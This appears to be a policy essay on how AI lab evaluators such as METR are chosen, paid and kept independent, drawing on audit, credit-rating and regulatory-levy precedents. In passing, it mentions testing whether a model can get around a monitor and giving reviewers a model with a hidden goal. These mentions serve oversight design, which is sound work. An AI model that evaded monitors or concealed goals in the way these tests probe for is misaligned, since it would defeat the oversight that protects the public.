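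In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that labs use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment shows how much an evaluator can depend on labs that don't pay it.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, because METR had previously had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR then made minor edits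 for accuracy and added some information.

However, any company could leave silently before it approved the release of its information. A fifth company could have joined in February, disliked its private report and left in April without readers knowing. There is no sign that this happened, but a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to leave, so the companies that remain may look better than the industry as a whole.

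The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without an explicit note.

METR was unusually frank about why it had accepted these terms. Its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls during it. The results included the silent exit and a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

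Each of these choices is defensible. Any careful reviewer drops weak and irrelevant claims, but the need for good relations can influence which claims the reviewer judges weak or irrelevant, and outsiders cannot check the claims that METR left out. Avoiding comparisons seems a more serious problem, because a government or a customer might badly want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards than this pilot did.

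### The dispute over evaluators' ties

The September pledges made METR much more prominent, and criticism soon followed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

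Gyges also disputes METR's financial independence. Labs give METR free access to tokens, the main product they sell, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. METR also has indirect links to Anthropic through donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the research centre from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

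The argument about tokens seems stronger than the one about RAND. A lab can stop supplying tokens at any time, and METR would notice immediately. The RAND money would soften a report only if Coefficient's backers wanted leniency and METR knew this and acted on it. METR's published objections to Anthropic's February risk report are some evidence that it does not act on any such wish. AVERI is more closely tied to those backers, because Coefficient gives to it directly.

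Bak-Coleman focuses more on the whole network than on any one evaluator. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Some people have ties to several groups. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, gives to both METR and AVERI. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which funds AVERI.

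This overlap in donors and advisers weakens the case for using several evaluators at once, since the groups may also share blind spots, but it does not show that any of them goes easy on a lab. Bak-Coleman's own complaint is about legitimacy. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the money reached their evaluators through a friendly charity. Most people would trust such an evaluator less, even if its work were good.

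Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the company under review or a direct competitor while evaluating it, but not whether they left such a job last month or hope to start one next month. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

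Bak-Coleman found both kinds of gap in METR's work. One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that report's checklist did not list the researcher as a recent employee. Bak-Coleman also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new evaluators, in 2025. A competitor's stake could bias a review towards harshness, and AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose such a stake but does not bar it.

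People in and around the White House have attacked the evaluators on other grounds. Curi reports that some officials and AI executives see the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top labs. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long made preventing AI catastrophe a priority. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This is a fair answer to the claim that the investigator was married to a sitting board member at the time, though it would help to know when discussions about the seat began.

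The complaint about effective altruism mixes a concern about ties with one about beliefs. People who expect AI to be dangerous may be too ready to find danger, which is the opposite of being too lenient with Anthropic. That worry is reasonable, but METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, a conclusion an alarmist would be unlikely to reach. The White House would prefer the industry to police itself, which would involve much closer ties than the ones its officials object to.

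Defenders of the evaluators reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. This explains why METR hires from labs, but not why someone discussing a job with Anthropic should help assess Anthropic. METR could have moved that person to another company's review for a few months. Not every team member needs a background at a lab, either. Brundage proposes mixing people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities.

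American cardiology associations let a guideline panel member who has a relevant financial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could preserve scarce expertise with a similar rule, letting a recent lab employee explain how a training system works but leaving the conclusions to colleagues.

The other main reply is that METR discloses its conflicts of interest. Critics have relied heavily on those disclosures, and a less honest organisation would have been harder to criticise. But a disclosed conflict matters more when readers cannot check the work themselves, as with METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

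Gyges' remaining objections concern size and authority. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. More funding could eventually close that gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation at scale. Authority is harder to get than staff. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.

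METR had earlier disclaimed any such role, stating in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, has likewise questioned whether AI is ready for audits. These statements are a good defence against the charge that METR oversold itself. They also support Gyges' objection to Amodei's comparison, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

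## What happens when the reviewed company picks and pays the reviewer

A reviewer that depends on a lab for next year's contract has a reason to soften a bad report, even if nobody at the lab threatens it. How strong that reason is depends on a few factors, and each of the usual reforms changes a different one.

### The reviewer's incentive

Suppose a reviewer has found something damaging and is deciding whether to report it. If it cares only about money and access, it will report the finding only when the expected cost of hiding it is greater than the expected cost of honesty:

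*p* × *L* > *b* + *q* × *V*

On the left, *p* is the chance that someone discovers the omission, and *L* is what the reviewer would then lose, such as its licence and other clients. On the right, *b* is any payment that depends on a good result, *V* is the value of future fees and access from the lab, and *q* is the extra chance of losing them after a bad report.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer values future fees from the lab at $7 million and continued access at another $3 million, and the lab has promised a $1 million bonus if the review goes well. Reporting a bad finding would lose the bonus and make the lab 40 percentage points more likely to cut the reviewer off, so its expected cost is $1 million plus 40% of $10 million, or $5 million. Hiding the finding carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the reviewer $30 million. The expected cost of hiding it is therefore only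 $1.5 million, so the reviewer keeps quiet.

A fixed fee removes the bonus, which lowers the cost of honesty to $4 million. That is still far more than $1.5 million, so the reviewer keeps quiet. Most proposals for AI review ban payments that depend on the result. The ban is sensible, but in this example it doesn't change what the reviewer does.

Random assignment affects *q*. If an outside body picks the reviewer at random from a pool and pays the fee, the lab can no longer take away the $7 million. It may still make access difficult, which puts 40% of $3 million, or $1.2 million, at risk. That is slightly less than $1.5 million, so the reviewer reports the finding.

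Repeat checks raise *p*, the chance of exposure. Suppose a second team redoes a random fifth of all reviews and would always notice the omission. *p* then rises from 5% to 24%, and the expected cost of hiding the finding rises to $7.2 million. The reviewer would therefore report the finding even if the lab still chose the reviewer and paid the bonus. If the second team were less competent, *p* would barely rise.

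Real reviewers are not this calculating, and many would report the finding even if it lost them money. But honest reviewers compete for work with less honest ones, and over time the inequality can determine which of them stay in business. The inequality also leaves out effort. A reviewer with guaranteed work has little reason to hide a finding but may also have little reason to look for one.

### The Gujarat experiment

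The best test of these reforms took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for half of a group of plants, and compared the two halves in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

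Everyone involved already thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treated plants, they made four changes over two years:

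- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. The typical visit came ten days after the audit.
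- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the control group, which had kept the old system. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. In a narrow band just under the limit were 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

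The treatment cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Treated auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% for the engineers. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the treated plants. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for the argument about AI evaluators' personal ties, which is mostly about whether the right people are doing the work.

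About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the control plants. The improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

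The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if an audit was accurate. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on them. A lab that faces no penalty for a bad review may behave more like the plants just over the limit.

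### Which part did the work?

The experiment cannot answer this, because every treated plant got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Two results suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy matter, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the control group, apparently because they realised they might be checked there too.

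Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. A flat fee from a central pool does little if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor. Back-checks are weak if a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, and without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and invent the readings as before. These arguments seem broadly right to me, but they are economic reasoning, not experimental findings. A lab that offers its evaluator a flat fee and changes nothing else can't cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that this works.

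### A handful of labs and few reviewers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Random assignment is a much weaker safeguard when there are few reviewers. Suppose four evaluators are qualified to review a frontier lab and an outside body picks one at random each year. Each has a one in four chance of being picked in any year, so an evaluator can expect to return before long, and the lab's staff will remember its last report. The lab can still delay handing over records or offer jobs to the reviewers it likes.

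The evaluators are also not interchangeable, since a group that specialises in biological weapons can't easily take over a study of deceptive models. An outside body could pick evaluators at random within each speciality, but some specialities might have only one to pick from.

Learning how a lab works also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor must do a lot of work to understand a client. That seems sensible for AI, although a longer assignment gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

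Back-checks are harder still, because nobody can measure whether "catastrophic risk is low" the way an engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same chemical. Two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about it. A second team could repeat narrower parts of a review, such as a count of suspicious transcripts or a test of whether a model can get around a monitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, since reviewers with the same outlook can make the same mistake.

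Another option is to test reviewers by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes the thing under inspection, then sees whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, an oversight body could give reviewers a model with a hidden goal, as researchers have done in an experiment. This would test whether reviewers can find a fault and are willing to report it, even if no one knows the true level of risk. However, the lab would have to help build the test, and some of its staff would have to keep it secret.

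In Gujarat, the engineers who did the back-checks came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. Brundage and colleagues see university researchers as a large, mostly untapped source of auditors. These researchers might be even more useful as back-checkers, because a short, well-defined task would fit around an academic job.

### Credit ratings

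Credit rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more than pollution auditors do, because credit rating, like AI evaluation, involves a few firms making difficult judgements about complicated products. Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates those bonds.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the results. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency could evidently see the problem.

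Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The inequality predicts this when *V* rises.

Reformers mostly tried to change the terms of payment. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies to require upfront payment for ratings. That makes it harder for a bond issuer to withhold a fee after seeing a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

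In 2010 the US Senate voted for something closer to the Gujarat design, in which a board would choose the agency that gave each complex debt product its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and to set up an assignment system if it judged that doing so would serve the public interest. The Commission published its study in 2012 but never set up the system. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

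If a proposal to assign credit raters could not pass after a financial crisis, a proposal to assign AI reviewers may struggle to pass before an AI disaster. The AI industry has the advantage that paid review is still new, so fewer firms have built a business on being chosen by the companies they review.

### Letting labs choose among licensed reviewers

Most American proposals for AI review let the lab choose its reviewer, but only from an approved group. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out an influential version. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A lab could opt in by choosing one, which would audit it every year and certify it if it met the standards. In return, the lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The protection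 would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour by the lab.

Ball wants several bodies because competition could keep compliance costs down and encourage new methods, such as AI agents that monitor a lab continuously. Different bodies could also specialise, for example in models whose weights are public. A single regulator might impose a bad method on everyone for years, which is a serious concern because nobody yet knows how best to test a safety claim.

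Competition might reward strict reviewers, because a lab with a good safety record gains more from a demanding reviewer's approval than from a certificate that anyone can get. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in related work that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, even under the old system. But that premium wasn't enough to make most audits honest, and a lab with something to hide would not pay it.

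Ball recognises that labs might choose the most lenient body. To deter this, he proposes that if the commission finds a body negligent and revokes its licence, every lab the body has certified loses its legal protection. A careful lab would therefore avoid a lax body, in case another client caused a disaster that led the commission to revoke the body's licence.

But this threat gets weaker as more labs join the lenient body. If that body certified three of the five largest labs, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure not to. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. In his example, revocation also comes after a model has caused major harm, which is late for a system intended to prevent catastrophes.

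Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a policy organisation that later sponsored California's SB 813. Early versions of the bill followed a similar plan. At first, the bill would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both provisions before the bill became law in September 2026.

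The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. An audit under the law's standards is relevant in court but does not settle the case, which greatly reduces the reward for finding a lenient reviewer but also reduces the reward for hiring any reviewer.

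The California law lets a designated organisation take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition sets *b* to zero in the inequality but doesn't change *q*. A market rate can also be too low to pay for a real audit. This happened in Gujarat because many of the customers did not want a real audit.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which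 are small sums for companies of this size.

The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that also covers other states. The signature could matter, since Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring one improves results, perhaps because a named person then has a reputation to lose. The law guarantees that some auditor will get the contract, but the developer still chooses which one, so a strict auditor can lose to a more lenient one.

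Other legislatures are considering licences for reviewers. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would have the attorney general license verification organisations, and one in the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence and an advisory council. The Virginia General Assembly asked a commission to study the idea first. In Congress, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the broader draft, a federal centre would license the reviewers, set their conflict-of-interest rules and receive their results, but the developer would still hire them.

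A licence mainly keeps out incompetent or dishonest reviewers, so a lab can still choose the licensed reviewer who is easiest to satisfy. To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. Governments would approve its standards, and its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

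Such a body could raise both *p* and *L*, much as the back-checks and accuracy pay did in Gujarat. It would be most useful if it repeated some audits, since an inspector who reads only the auditor's paperwork will miss whatever the auditor left out. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. A lab whose share price fell after an honest report might sue, and fear of a lawsuit gives auditors another reason not to report honestly.

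They do not choose a payment model, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 do not end payment by the audited company.

Reviewers can still compete when they are assigned to the companies they review. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the scheme than it could use, and in the second year their pay depended on how their accuracy ranked against other auditors'. They competed to satisfy the people who checked their work rather than the plants they audited. AI reviewers could also develop rival methods and compete for places in a pool, with an outside body deciding who reviews which lab. This would keep much of what Ball values in competition while preventing labs from choosing their own reviewers.

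### Rules on who can be appointed

Some people should be ineligible to review a lab, no matter who appoints the reviewer. Equity bans, cooling-off periods and rotation limit who can take a particular job and for how long, though they are often treated as general ethics rules.

An **equity ban** stops reviewers from owning part of the company they review. Many AI experts hold shares from earlier jobs, and some labs have been private companies, whose shares former employees could not always sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the lab, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Index funds are a harder case, since an auditor may own a small piece of a lab through a pension.

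A **cooling-off period** makes people wait before moving between a lab and its reviewer. A wait before joining the reviewer limits loyalty to old colleagues, and a wait before joining the lab makes a job there less valuable as a reward for leniency. But cooling-off periods also exclude some of the people who know most about how labs work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent lab employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor from elsewhere. They admit the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. Ball suggests keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards of private review bodies and capping their share of the staff.

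**Rotation** limits how long one reviewer can stay with one lab. In the final year of a fixed term, the lab has no renewal to withhold, so *V* falls. But before the experiment, Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting, probably because departing auditors still wanted work from other plants and a reputation for leniency helped them get it. Rotation among three or four AI evaluators would have the same weakness, and each lab would soon see the same evaluators again.

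A limit on income from any one client would reduce *V* more directly. Other fields often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and more than ten to stay below 10%. Few evaluators could find that many frontier labs to review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also serve smaller AI companies. A specialist that works only on frontier models would need to get most of its money from sources other than the labs it reviews.

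## Levies and fees on the industry

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, set by a public rule, that pays for a stated purpose. If a levy funded outside review of AI labs, the money would still come from the labs, but no lab could punish a critical reviewer by withholding payment. Reviewers would then have much less financial reason to soften a report. Some pressure would remain, because the labs would lobby whoever sets the size of the levy.

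### How a levy works

A levy needs a rule for which companies are liable, often with a threshold that exempts small ones. It also needs a base for calculating how much each company pays, which could be revenue, market value, number of users or computing power.

Some levies have a fixed rate:

*fee* = *rate* × *company's base*

Under a levy of 1% of revenue, a company with revenue of $500 million pays $5 million, whatever its competitors do. The total collected rises and falls with the industry's revenue.

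Other levies start from a budget and divide it:

*fee* = *budget* × (*company's base* ÷ *total base of all liable companies*)

Dividing a set budget among the companies gives the funded body a predictable income, but if one company drops out, the rest pay more. Someone also has to approve the budget, usually every year, and can cut it after an unwelcome report. A levy charged at a fixed rate gives politicians fewer chances to interfere, though they can still change the rate.

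It also makes sense for someone other than the reviewer to collect the money, because a reviewer that had to chase the labs for payment would be arguing with them about money while investigating them.

### The accounting support fee

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies, and Brundage and colleagues modeled their "auditor of auditors" for AI on it.

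The PCAOB gets most of its income from the accounting support fee. Public companies pay this fee in proportion to their market value, and broker-dealers, which trade securities, pay in proportion to their capital. The audit firms under inspection do not pay it, and companies worth less than $75 million are exempt. The fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. A company with 1% of the total market value would therefore pay about $2.8 million. Refusing to pay is impractical because an auditor is not allowed to give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue.

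Public companies have some interest in lenient inspections, since thorough audits cost them more. But each pays a small share of the total, and none votes on the budget or has a say in the inspectors' findings.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and review the working papers. The PCAOB publishes the failings it finds in those audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's wider quality controls secret for a year. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the criticisms are never published.

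This rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly. A similar rule could work for a weakness in an AI lab's security, which attackers might exploit if they read about it. It would work much less well for a misleading safety claim, because governments and customers might rely on the claim for a year and never learn that it was wrong.

There is decent evidence that the inspections make auditors stricter. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised experiment in Gujarat.

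The PCAOB's secure income did not prevent its best-known failure, a leak through its staff. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

The more recent pressure is political. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and must approve its budget and fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows how early the SEC gets involved in the budget. In March 2025 the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans for 2026, and the SEC replied with guidance. SEC staff then examined a preliminary budget, and the SEC sent a "passback" letter in November. The PCAOB adopted its budget only after that letter, and the SEC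 approved it in January 2026.

The resulting budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The fee fell by 18.4%, and the PCAOB will presumably cover most of the difference with money left over from earlier years. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff during 2026.

SEC chair Atkins called the PCAOB's 2026 budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" (*Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, 2026). He also said that the fee works as a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). In 2025 the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

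Inspectors who know that the SEC can cut their budget, replace their board and perhaps absorb their organisation have a reason to avoid annoying it, even though no single company can reduce their funding. None of this shows that a company or an audit firm changed a finding. A government may reasonably decide that a watchdog costs too much, and a 9.4% cut is not crippling.

Federal spending rules also apply to the PCAOB's money, although it comes from companies rather than taxpayers. Under a 2011 law on automatic spending cuts, the PCAOB must hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, until 2027. A levy for AI review would need an explicit exemption from such rules.

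### Britain's gambling levy

In April 2025 Britain began charging gambling operators a levy to fund research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. The levy replaced voluntary payments that were much like the way AI labs now support safety work. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, had required operators to give money to at least one organisation in the field, but operators chose the organisation and the Commission had no power to set the amount.

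The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. Many operators were not paying their fair share, and people perceived that the industry had improper influence over where the money went. Even good research loses much of its value if the public distrusts it because of who paid for it, so the government did not have to prove that any particular study was biased.

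Each operator now pays a percentage of its gross gambling yield, which is roughly what it keeps after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates of 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.2% for bingo halls and 0.1% for some smaller categories. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, above the forecast of £90 million to £100 million. In *Gambling*, the minister Murray (2025) told Parliament that online and other remote operators supplied about 83% of it.

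The Gambling Commission collects the UK's statutory gambling levy. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, spends most of the research share. That share came to £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy*.

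Gambling operators in Britain have no vote on the levy's rates or the research agenda, and they cannot withdraw their money from a researcher who embarrasses them. Ministers have much more influence. The regulations that created the levy do not fix the split between research, prevention and treatment, so a government could shrink the research share without changing the levy. The government also taxes gambling, which gives ministers a reason to want a healthy industry. It plans to review the system by 2030.

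Companies may still gain influence through research partnerships. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* describes a dispute over UKRI's call for industry partners. UKRI clarified that its definition of industry covered all sectors, not just gambling. The campaigner Will Prochaska welcomed this but said the call could still include organisations with gambling money and an interest in steering the research. The dispute is evidence that capture was possible, but not that it occurred. UKRI has since funded a research centre with rules meant to keep out industry influence, though it is too early to tell whether they work.

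An AI levy could run into the same problem even more easily, because researchers can study gambling without a casino's help but often need a lab's cooperation to study its frontier models.

### Drug-review fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund its review. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved prescription product, up to a limit. Fees of this kind pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

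The FDA starts from a revenue target, which it adjusts for inflation and workload. It collects 20% of the target from applications and 80% from the yearly product charges:

*application fee* = 0.2 × *revenue target* ÷ *expected number of applications*

*product fee* = 0.8 × *revenue target* ÷ *expected number of fee-paying products*

The money comes mostly from drugs that the FDA has already approved, but this gives the agency little financial incentive to approve more. The revenue target is set in advance, so more products mainly mean a lower fee on each. A company also pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug.

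The industry influences the FDA mostly by helping to set its goals. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with drug companies' trade associations over how much the companies will pay and what the agency will do in return. The FDA also holds consultation meetings with patient and consumer groups, but these groups don't pay the fees. The current agreement runs until September 2027.

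Under these agreements, the FDA aims to act on 90% of applications for new kinds of drug within a set time after formally accepting them, which is ten months for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs. Either an approval or a rejection meets the deadline, so the companies that pay the fees can influence the agency's budget and agenda without having a say in whether it approves a particular drug.

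Even so, a deadline can affect a reviewer's decision. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion.

By contrast, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. Both studies could be right, since deadlines may cause some hasty approvals and still save lives overall.

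The balance could easily be different for AI. Patients can die waiting for a slow drug review, while a slow review of a chatbot upgrade mostly costs the lab money. Labs already give evaluators short deadlines, such as the ten business days METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. If labs could renegotiate a review body's goals every five years, they would probably ask for more deadlines like this, which could influence reviews without the labs asking anyone to change a finding.

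### The EU's supervisory fee

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them for the cost. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains the calculation. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services according to how many users each has and how many days of the year it was supervised. No company's total fee can exceed 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit. When a company reaches this cap, the others pay the remainder.

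A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has or however much work it creates for the regulator. Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, complained about this, and Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports that X and Amazon contributed almost nothing. The complaint is self-interested but fair, because profit is a poor measure of how much supervision a company needs, even if it reasonably reflects what the company can afford.

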